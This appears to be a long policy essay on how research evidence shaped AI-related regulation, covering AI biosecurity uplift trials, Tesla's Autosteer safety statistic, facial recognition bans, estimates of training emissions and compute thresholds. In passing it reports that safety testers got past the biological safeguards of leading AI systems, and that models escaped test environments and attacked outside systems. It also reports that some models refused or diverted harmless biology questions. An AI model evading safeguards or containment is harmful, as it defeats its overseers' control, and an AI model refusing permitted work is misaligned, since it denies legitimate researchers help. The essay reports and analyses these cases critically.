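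Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. The AI group's loss of confidence is a reason for caution about studies that rely on users' own estimates of uplift, since people who have not used the tool, or have only just started, may expect too much of it.

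### What nine completions can show

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so the comparison between groups rests on very few cases. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. Given the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6 percent, they calculate that a doubling of the odds, to about 12 percent success, would have been statistically significant only 36 percent of the time. A tripling, to about 17 percent, would have been significant 73 percent of the time. The trial therefore cannot rule out that AI access doubled the odds of success.

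A null result can still rule out some larger effects. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says its result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right.

The result also surprised forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict it, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was 12 percent success with the internet alone and 27 percent with AI. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 percent.

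The forecasters expected 27 percent of novices to succeed with AI. They were clearly wrong about this, because only 4 of 77 succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13 percent. They also expected AI to multiply a novice's chance of success by 2.25. That ratio falls inside the trial's interval, so they may or may not have been wrong about it.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

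The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so even someone who finished would have been a long way from a weapon. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks, practise using chatbots, or already have some training. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, although doing so might have helped them find mistakes. However, those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use might not have changed the result.

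### Larger effects on computers

A study of work done on computers had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices answered about 5 percent correctly with the internet alone and just over 17 percent with several AI models. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts using only the internet.

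Zhang and colleagues describe the increase from 5 to 17 percent as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. 17 percent is only a little over three times 5 percent. The error is small, but it makes a strong result look stronger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September that officials are more likely to read than the original paper, repeats the phrase.

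The design was also looser than the laboratory trial's. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 participants who did the coding tasks, but the ten who did the other tasks alternated between working with and without AI. Some of the questions and answers were available online. In the one set where AI made no clear difference, participants had received the key scientific paper at the start, which suggests that much of AI's benefit elsewhere came from helping them find information. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them.

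None of this seems enough to explain away a threefold improvement. The bigger problem is how far Zhang and colleagues extend the result. They write that AI may be lowering the barrier of specialised expertise and "tacit technical knowledge", the practical skill acquired by doing the work. But their participants did no practical work, and they themselves call AI's effect in a laboratory "an urgent open question".

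The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly reports that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan compared with a group using the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is again a ratio of odds, so if a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, slightly over half of the AI group would have. The institute adds that in its internal studies novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who interacted with the model more did better, unlike in Active Site's trial. This does not show that the extra interaction helped, because more persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

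Together, the trials show that by 2025 AI clearly helped novices find information and write plans. Whether it also helped them complete laboratory work was uncertain, and any benefit was probably modest.

### Why the models' mistakes matter

The gap between the computer and laboratory results has two plausible explanations. Novices may have failed because they lacked practical skill, in which case a better chatbot might not help them much. But if they failed because the chatbots gave them bad advice, the protection would disappear as the models improved.

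In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations, concentrating on one task that required some choices on a computer before work at the bench. Hong and colleagues' records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had made the right choices, of whom 12 (21 percent) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had started at the bench with an approach that could have worked. Of those, 41 percent succeeded, so lack of skill at the bench explains less of the failure than it first appeared.

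Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people, and that they cope better with poorly written questions. They expect that a trial with newer models could find more uplift, which is reasonable. However, the 29 people who chose correctly may have been more able than the others, in which case correct advice would not have raised everyone to 41 percent. The reanalysis also does not change the trial's main comparison, in which the group with AI did no better than the group without it.

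The trial is less reassuring about current systems because, as METR notes, AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Its designers had chosen the best models available, so they avoided the fault that Gringras and Salahshoor found in much of the literature, but their results still went out of date.

### Trials of later models

Developers have run human trials of some newer models, mostly by having participants write plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic, which had used groups of eight to ten people.

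Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates were asked to write a complete plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 kinds of error that would guarantee failure. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors and did significantly better than the six who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete plan. Groups this small give unstable results. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, more than the 5.6 in an earlier group that used the older Opus 4.5 but had an extra day.

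In a June 2026 trial of Claude Mythos 5, five teams instead had to construct a plausible scenario for a biological catastrophe. Each team had a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. Anthropic reports that the teams felt the model helped them moderately or a lot at most stages, but that every plan still had critical gaps. Anthropic describes no control group for this trial, and the MIT study, which tested far less capable models three years earlier, didn't have one either.

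A separate exercise on protecting crops from disease may be more informative. All the teams had AI, and two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams that included specialists. This result could be chance, since there were only six teams, but it suggests that AI can make up for missing specialist knowledge when its users already have scientific training. Anthropic judged the risk that Mythos 5 would help create new kinds of weapon to be low, but higher than for any earlier model, and gave only approved users access to its full biological abilities.

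Other recent tests have no human participants. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which OpenAI's model carried out a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. A model that can do the work itself might matter more than one that advises a beginner, but a simulation omits the physical difficulties that stopped most participants in Active Site's trial.

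### Choosing what to compare a model with

"Uplift" refers to different comparisons in these trials. Hong and colleagues compared access to AI with access to an internet from which they had removed AI. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools people had in 2023. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a virus better with Beam, a new model, than with Kimi K3, an existing model whose weights anyone can download. That trial was small, involved no laboratory work and did not produce a statistically significant result.

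Each comparison suits a different decision. A developer deciding whether to release one more model might reasonably ask what it adds to Kimi K3, because an attacker can already use Kimi K3. But if every developer reasons this way, the total risk can grow a great deal without any single release appearing to matter. If each of ten successive models made an attacker 10 percent more likely to succeed than the one before, together they would make success about 2.6 times as likely. A government that wants to know how much danger AI has added in total needs a fixed starting point, such as the internet without AI. The NTIA's test used both closed models and older technology as points of comparison, and a regulator who repeated it today would get different answers from the two comparisons.

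### Tighter safeguards and their side effects

Developers strengthened safeguards without waiting for the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own small trials, which found notable uplift in planning, contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute tested the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one system's safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the other's. The Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, and it reports much less progress in safeguarding open models.

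Some of these measures also block harmless work. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions to a weaker model, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In September, for *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked six models a question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Anthropic's older Opus 5 and all four open models answered, and a molecular biologist gave the best open models higher marks than Opus 5.

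That was one question with one judge, so it does not show how often researchers run into refusals, but it illustrates a limit of safeguards that only some companies adopt. If open models answer the same question well, a closed model's refusal delays honest researchers but barely hinders attackers. Refusing is worthwhile only when the closed model can provide dangerous information that open models cannot.

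### Whether the early alarm was justified

The alarm over biological risk in 2023 produced few strict rules. The Markey and Budd bills would have required assessments and a strategy, and the NTIA declined to restrict open weights. If anything was too strict, it was probably some of the companies' own safeguards, but it is hard to say by how much without knowing what the blocked questions would have led to.

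Soice and colleagues overclaimed when they wrote as though chatbots would soon put pandemic agents within reach of people with no laboratory training. The controlled trials of 2024 found that chatbots gave little or no benefit even in writing plans, and novices with much better models in 2025 mostly failed at simplified versions of the laboratory work.

The claim has done better as a forecast. Those who said in 2023 that later models would give novices substantial help with planning and technical questions were right. We don't yet know whether the forecast will hold for laboratory work, but the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues makes that more plausible than the 2025 trial alone did. The early studies gave little support for the forecast, since their results would have looked the same if chatbots had turned out to be useless to attackers.

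The danger may also come from people with scientific training. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biology that the company considered risky (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). These cases have no control group either, so they cannot show how much Claude helped. But trained people can recognise bad advice and already have practical skills, and none of the laboratory trials described here measured how much AI helps them.

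Forecasters have already said how a repeat of Active Site's trial would change their estimate of the risk. After seeing the first result, they expected only about 7 percent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

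## Case histories of rules compared with later findings

The 2023 biology studies led to few binding rules, so later trials could not show whether governments had regulated correctly. Later evidence can be compared with what officials decided or considered in four other areas: Tesla's steering software, police facial recognition, the carbon emissions of training AI models, and laws that apply to models above a compute threshold.

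### Tesla's Autosteer and the 40 percent figure

In May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without ordering a recall. The agency wrote in its closing report that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by almost 40 percent after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers within a lane. Electrek reported the rates as 1.3 crashes per million miles before installation and 0.8 after. The finding came from NHTSA's own analysis of Tesla's data rather than a research paper, and the agency published neither the data nor the number of crashes.

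Quality Control Systems Corp., a small statistics company in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the data in February 2017. NHTSA refused, saying that release could cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm", and handed the data over only in November 2018, after Quality Control Systems had sued. The company's reanalysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), found that the fall in the crash rate depended on how NHTSA had treated missing mileage.

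NHTSA divided the number of crashes in which an airbag opened by the miles driven. It counted 86 crashes in 65 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 236 million miles after. But for most of the 43,781 cars, the data did not give the exact mileage at which Autosteer was installed, and NHTSA counted the unknown miles as zero. For one group of 14,260 cars, it included 15 crashes but no miles from before Autosteer. Another group added three such crashes. Leaving out these 18 crashes reduces the fall in the crash rate from 39 percent to about 22 percent.

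Another 8,881 cars had a gap between the last mileage reading before Autosteer installation and the first reading after it. The gaps total about 59 million miles, 2.6 times the pre-installation mileage that NHTSA counted for these cars. The crash rate in this group rose from 0.44 to 0.71 per million miles if all the missing miles came before installation, but fell from 1.59 to 0.37 if they all came after. The data are not enough to determine which is closer to the truth, although Quality Control Systems Corp. showed that the gaps were largest in cars with few recorded miles before Autosteer, which suggests that NHTSA missed a lot of early driving.

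Only 5,714 cars, 13 percent of the total, had complete records. Their crash rate rose 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is weak evidence too, although some news reports presented it as the corrected result. It is based on 32 crashes before and 64 after, and by a rough calculation, the true rise could be anywhere between about 4 and 140 percent. The cars with complete records may also have been unusual. Quality Control Systems Corp. said it could not vouch for the data, and noted that in its own statistical model, driving more miles oddly seemed to make a crash less likely.

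Even perfect mileage records would not have isolated Autosteer's effect. The rates covered all driving, whether or not Autosteer was on. Tesla had also introduced automatic emergency braking before Autosteer, so some of the miles driven before Autosteer was installed also lacked emergency braking. NHTSA could have used a control group of the same models without Autopilot, but it asked Tesla only about cars with Autopilot.

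Tesla promoted the claim, as Claims Journal (2019) noted, and Bloomberg called Autopilot "vindicated" in a headline. In September 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, concluded that Autopilot's design had let the driver in Florida stop paying attention for long periods. NHTSA did not open another broad investigation of Autopilot until August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. This time it studied whether Autopilot undermined drivers' supervision and compared it with other manufacturers' systems. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. NHTSA later linked foreseeable misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes.

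People who think the 40 percent figure delayed regulation can cite that sequence of events. A regulator that has publicly credited a product with a large safety benefit will find it awkward to restrict that product. Quality Control Systems Corp. complained that the claim had become a policy of tolerating crashes.

However, NHTSA had other reasons for closing the 2017 case. It found that emergency braking systems of the time were not designed for a truck crossing the car's path, and it said it was not ruling out a defect. The timing also suggests that the figure was not the main cause. By May 2018 NHTSA was calling the analysis "cursory", and in 2019 it told reporters it was reviewing the reanalysis "with interest", according to Autocar Pro's *Tesla safety rating labelled 'implausible' in new report*. If the figure had been holding the agency back, it should have moved faster after that, but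 it took another two and a half years.

The later findings do not show that Autosteer made driving more dangerous overall. The count of thirteen fatal crashes is not adjusted for miles driven, which is a version of the fault in the earlier statistic. A better-supported conclusion is that NHTSA went years without remedying a known problem, driver inattention, and that a flawed statistic made this easier to defend. The debate has since moved to Tesla's newer Full Self-Driving software. Senator Markey's office has argued that misleading safety statistics undermine NHTSA's ability to evaluate it.

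### Gender Shades and the city bans

In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate among the programs was 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women.

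The study was sound, and all three companies soon released much better programs. In a follow-up the next year, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped from 20.8 to 1.5 percent. But the study tested programs that guess a person's gender, while police use facial recognition to search a database for the person in a photograph. A program can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

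Campaigners and politicians nevertheless cited *Gender Shades* in debates over police searches. San Francisco banned its city departments from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Oakland, Boston, Portland and others followed. Supporters of the bans also cited a 2018 test in which the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's identification software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Unlike *Gender Shades*, this test measured identification, though Amazon objected that the group had used a looser matching threshold than it recommended to police.

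Seven months after San Francisco's vote, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, published better evidence. It had tested 189 facial recognition programs on more than 18 million photographs. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many programs wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others. These false matches were generally more common for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, but several programs developed in China did well on East Asian faces. In searches of a mugshot database, many programs produced more false matches for Black women. However, some of the most accurate programs showed no detectable difference between groups.

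The councils had cited a study of a task they weren't regulating, but its general message about bias turned out to be right for many programs that did the task they were regulating. Castro's objection fairly criticizes Canada's citation of the same research, but NIST's results do not support the idea that the concern about bias was a mistake. They do suggest that a city could have bought a program without this bias.

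NIST's tests also leave out much of what happens in an investigation. A police search typically returns a list of the closest faces even if the person sought is not in the database, so a good program may supply a convincing lookalike. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 over stolen watches after a security contractor who had not seen the theft picked him from a photo lineup that included the facial recognition match. By January 2025, the Washington Post had identified at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a match, most of them Black. These cases cannot give an error rate because nobody knows how many searches American police run, and there are probably other wrongful arrests that never became public.

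In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed to a rule narrower than a ban, under which its police would not arrest anyone based only on a match or on a lineup that followed directly from one. If that rule prevents most wrongful arrests, a full ban is stricter than necessary for this particular harm. Comparing wrongful arrests in cities with a ban, cities with Detroit's rule and cities with neither would help test this, but it would take many years because such arrests are so rare, or so rarely discovered.

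Some places have relaxed their bans. New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 but in 2022 allowed police to use it for violent crimes. Virginia replaced a near-total ban on local police use with a law that requires, among other things, that the software score at least 98 percent accuracy in a NIST test and vary little between demographic groups. Virginia's rule fits the evidence better than the earlier bans did because it depends on how a particular program performs at identification, though it doesn't address police lineups.

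A repeal is not evidence that the ban was too strict. New Orleans changed its policy during a rise in violent crime, and a 2023 Politico review of the city's records found that searches had rarely led to arrests. Research on the effects of police facial recognition is also unsettled. In a 2024 study of 268 American cities, Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues linked its use to lower homicide rates and found no increase in racial disparities in arrests. Two years earlier, Johnson and other colleagues had linked it to larger disparities. Neither result is conclusive, because cities that adopt the technology differ in many ways from those that don't.

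Another reply from supporters of the bans is that accuracy was never the main point. San Francisco also objected in its ordinance to continuous government monitoring, which a perfectly accurate program would make easier. On this view, no accuracy test could show that the ban was too strict. This is a good reply, but it means *Gender Shades* should have had little weight in the decision.

The bans were also too narrow in some respects. San Francisco's ban covered city departments but not shops. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in mainly Black and Asian areas. The bans also let companies keep selling software that classifies people by gender, the only kind *Gender Shades* had tested.

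### The five-car estimate

In 2019 Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated the carbon emissions of several language models. Their largest estimate, 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide (284 tonnes), was about as much as five American cars emit over their lifetimes, including manufacture. It became the best-known figure about AI and the climate.

The figure was for a neural architecture search, not for training an ordinary model. In such a search, a program trains thousands of small networks to find a good design. Google researchers had done this once to find the Evolved Transformer, an improved version of the standard design for language models. In the same paper, Strubell and colleagues estimated that training BERT, a widely used language model, emitted 1,438 pounds, less than a four-hundredth as much. But MIT Technology Review reported in its headline that "training a single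 AI model" could emit as much as five cars, and most readers probably never learned about the search.

A Google team led by David Patterson showed in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that the estimate was also much too high. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that the search trained full-sized models, but it used a smaller model, which cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3. It also processed less data at each step, which cut the computation by another factor of eight. Correcting for both lowers the estimate from 284 tonnes to about 15.

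The team's final figure was 3.2 tonnes, about one eighty-ninth of the original estimate. The remaining fivefold difference comes from Google's more efficient chips and data center. That part was not really a mistake, because Strubell and colleagues had asked what the search would emit on common hardware in an average American data center. Saying the estimate was 89 times too high therefore wrongly counts the difference in hardware and data center as part of the error.

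Google had an interest in the lower number, but it also had the records, and its account of the search is specific enough to check. *Primer* (2021), which describes another search at Google, scaled the corrected figure to that search and arrived at about 2.1 tonnes. But two years after the correction, *Counting Carbon* (2023) still gave the old figure as the emissions of "training and fine-tuning" a large model with architecture search. It also pointed out that researchers had no single accepted method of estimating emissions, which helps explain why the two teams' estimates differed so much.

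Google's researchers then made their own forecast in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). They calculated that better models, chips and data centers, along with locations that have cleaner electricity, could cut the emissions of a given training task 65-fold within about two years. That may well be right for a fixed task, but developers did not keep the task fixed. Google's 2021 paper had already put the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 552 tonnes. This was almost twice the discredited figure, which had been far too high for a small search in 2019. In 2024, Meta estimated a far larger 8,930 tonnes for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a leading model, based on the average electricity supply where it was trained.

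Training is also only part of the total, because every use of a model takes energy. In August 2025 Google reported that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as watching television for nine seconds. That measurement leaves out training, and a median gives little information about the long tasks that AI agents now carry out. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centers of all kinds used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and might use twice as much electricity by 2030. A legislator interested in power grids needs the agency's estimate, and neither it nor Google's figure can be calculated from the other.

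No law seems to have depended on the five-car estimate. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy a model is known or estimated to use. In the United States, a bill that Senator Markey introduced in 2024 would have had federal agencies study AI's environmental effects and set up voluntary reporting, but it did not pass. The estimate helped put the subject on the agenda and may have influenced both measures. But asking for energy figures would make sense whether the search had emitted 284 tonnes or three, because outsiders did not have Google's records and Strubell and colleagues had to guess at the details.

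If a government had taxed or capped emissions from training in 2019 by applying the five-car figure to every model, it would have held the developers of a model like BERT responsible for more than 400 times their emissions.

### Compute thresholds

Governments wanted to identify the most powerful AI models before anyone had tested them, and several chose to use the amount of computation used in training. The research behind this choice is mostly about "scaling laws". In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, found that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, falls smoothly as developers increase computation, data and model size together. The loss follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times as much computation reduces it by about 11 percent.

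Developers can estimate the computation used to train a model by multiplying its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of pieces of text it trains on, and then by six. The largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion pieces of text, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

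| Rule | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 operations | Developers report to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 operations | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test the model and report incidents |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Safety plans, and the ability to shut a model down |
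| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 operations, with further duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Published safety information and incident reports |

The scaling research supports part of the reasoning behind these rules, because it shows that more computation improves prediction if the methods stay the same. But it did not measure danger or produce either threshold. Officials seem to have set the thresholds near or just above the largest models of 2023. Early evidence also suggested that computation was an incomplete guide to capability. In 2022 a DeepMind team trained two models with about the same computation, and the one with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text did better on nearly every test.

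Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use computation to decide which models deserve a closer look, not to measure risk. Developers can calculate it before training begins, and it is harder to manipulate than a test score. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold also spares small companies. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 largely on these grounds, and contrasts it with a Michigan bill that would cover companies based on their spending.

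Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued the same year that the relationship between computation and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support a fixed number. Better methods let developers get the same ability from less computation, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as software progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates a roughly sixfold gain each year by putting many benchmarks on one scale and comparing models' scores with their training computation. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take about a tenth as many in December 2026.

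Chips also get cheaper and companies spend more, so more developers will cross any fixed threshold. Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that this could widen the law's scope over time. The two trends can make the same threshold both too broad and too narrow, covering a large model that has become ordinary while missing a smaller one with dangerous abilities.

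In December 2026 Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, published the best evidence so far that the second problem is real. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that were among the most capable in the world at release, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan also reported that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than extra computation had, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation Anthropic used.

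These are a company's statements about its own products, and Kaplan did not give a figure for each model. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum discussion of the post, one participant noted that the wording does not rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. That participant guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could reproduce it with 10^26. If so, the threshold still covers the most capable models of 2026, but only barely.

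The legal effect is smaller than it first appears. Under SB 53, a company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above 10^26 operations, so Anthropic is covered if Mythos or Fable is above that threshold. But the duty to publish a report on each new model applies only to models above the threshold. A company could release a highly capable model below it without that report, although Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. The threshold matters more for a company that has never started training a model above it, because that company would have no duties as a frontier developer, however capable its models were. In Europe, the lower threshold probably covers most leading models, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it.

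California's legislators anticipated some of this. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks. The law counts computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving computation to later stages. It also requires a state agency to review the definitions every year (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). A yearly review is sensible because methods change, but at a sixfold annual gain the definition could be well out of date before the legislature acts on the agency's advice.

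There are few good replacements. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on loss. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful for research but sees problems with using it as a limit. One problem is that it measures a model after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. Tests of dangerous abilities measure something closer to what legislators care about, but they have the same construct validity problems that auditors have found in benchmarks. Developers also can't run these tests until they have a model to test.

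California has meanwhile moved towards stricter rules. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought might give the public a false sense of security. Two years later he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations include baseline standards for all AI developers, compulsory outside testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). His office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems.

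Critics of Newsom's veto of SB 1047 can fairly say that California is now considering powers it turned down in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Newsom's defenders can answer that the incidents had not happened yet, and that his objection to a law based on model size looks stronger after Kaplan's disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a law meant to produce evidence for later laws, and on that reading the change of course in 2026 was part of the plan.

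The incidents would be more informative if the state published how much computation went into each model involved. If nearly all the models were above 10^26 operations, the threshold covered the right models and the duties attached to it were too weak. If many were below, the threshold was the problem, and stricter duties for models above it would not have helped.

### What would settle each case

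None of the four decisions can yet be confidently called too strict or too lax, mainly because nobody has measured the harm that would have occurred under a different rule. The evidence still needed to judge each decision is fairly specific.

| Decision | What someone would have to measure | Too lax if | Too strict if |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA closes its Autopilot case without a recall | Crashes on similar roads by the same models with and without Autosteer | Cars with Autosteer crash more, or better driver monitoring would have prevented crashes | Not possible, as NHTSA imposed no restriction |
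| Cities ban their police from using facial recognition | Wrongful arrests and solved crimes under a ban, under Detroit's rule and under no rule | Much of the harm comes from shops and other users outside the ban | Detroit's rule prevents as many wrongful arrests and police solve more crimes |
| The EU requires developers to document energy use | What the paperwork costs and whether anyone acts on it | Emissions grow and disclosure changes nothing | Nobody uses the figures |
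| California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations | The abilities of models on either side of the line, and the harm they do | Dangerous models fall below it | Most models above it are harmless |

Even with these measurements, people could still disagree about the bans because they tolerate different amounts of risk or object to surveillance as such. The date of the comparison also matters. A threshold of 10^26 operations may have suited the models of 2023 but missed some important ones in 2026. In that case, the mistake was leaving the threshold unchanged rather than adopting it in the first place.

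Whether flawed research caused the decision is also a separate question. It contributed most clearly in the Autosteer case, where the regulator, NHTSA, published the flawed analysis itself, but NHTSA also had other reasons to close the investigation. *Gender Shades* did not claim to have tested identification, and the scaling researchers did not propose a legal limit. In both cases the research was better than the way others used it, so stricter standards for the original papers would have changed little.

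### How famous cases mislead

These four cases are well known because somebody went back to check them or because the rule was controversial. Suppose 10 of 100 rules rest on flawed research, and journalists write about five of those 10 but only two of the other 90. Five of the seven well-known cases would then involve flawed research, although flawed research affected only a tenth of the rules. Neither a flawed paper that no official read nor an uncontroversial rule based on sound evidence would appear among the well-known cases.

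The choice of cases may also distort which kind of error seems more common. Google had the records and a good reason to correct an estimate that made it look bad. Tesla had no such reason to correct a figure that made it look good, and outsiders needed a lawsuit and 21 months to get the data. If these cases are typical, exaggerated harms get corrected sooner than exaggerated benefits when companies hold the data. Exaggerated harms would then be overrepresented among known errors, and readers might conclude that flawed research mostly makes rules too strict.

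A fairer sample would start from decisions rather than scandals. Researchers could take every defect investigation that NHTSA closed in a given year, or every American city that voted on facial recognition, including those that rejected a ban. They could then record what evidence officials had, whether it was sound, and what happened afterwards. Most cases would probably be unremarkable, and some of the evidence would be impossible to obtain, but the sample would show how often officials relied on unsound evidence, which a list of examples cannot.

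## What higher research standards cost

A control group would have made the MIT chatbot study far more useful. If NHTSA had published its crash data in 2017, statisticians could have found the problem with the 40 percent figure about two years sooner. But such precautions have drawbacks, and Lipton and Steinhardt list the main objections to their own proposals. A fast, careless process may reach the truth sooner than a slow, careful one. Strict review may keep out unusual ideas, and long revisions use up effort that could go into new research. Some researchers may be better at inventing things and others at checking them, and if so, making everyone do both would be wasteful.

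### The comparison with training a neural network

Readers of an early draft made the point about speed by comparing research to gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network. The training program calculates how a small change in each of the network's settings would affect its average error, which is called the gradient, and then adjusts the settings to reduce the error. In full gradient descent, the program goes through every training example before each adjustment. In stochastic gradient descent, it estimates the gradient from a new small random sample each time.

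With a million examples and samples of 100, the stochastic method makes 10,000 adjustments with the computation the full method uses for one. Each estimate is rougher, but random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so 10,000 times as much data makes an estimate about 100 times as precise. Many rough adjustments therefore usually work better than a single precise one. In the same way, researchers might learn more from ten quick papers than from one careful paper.

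The comparison assumes the errors are random. An estimate from a random sample is right on average, so over many adjustments the errors mostly cancel out. Errors in machine learning papers often don't cancel out. In the civil-war and fluid-flow studies, for example, they consistently made machine learning look better than it was. If most papers err in the same direction, publishing more of them makes people more confident in the wrong answer.

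Programmers usually make smaller adjustments towards the end of training a model, because large ones would keep overshooting the best settings. Researchers can similarly change their minds a little with each new paper. A legislator who writes a law because of one striking study makes one large adjustment, and may not get to make another for years.

### The ImageNet paper

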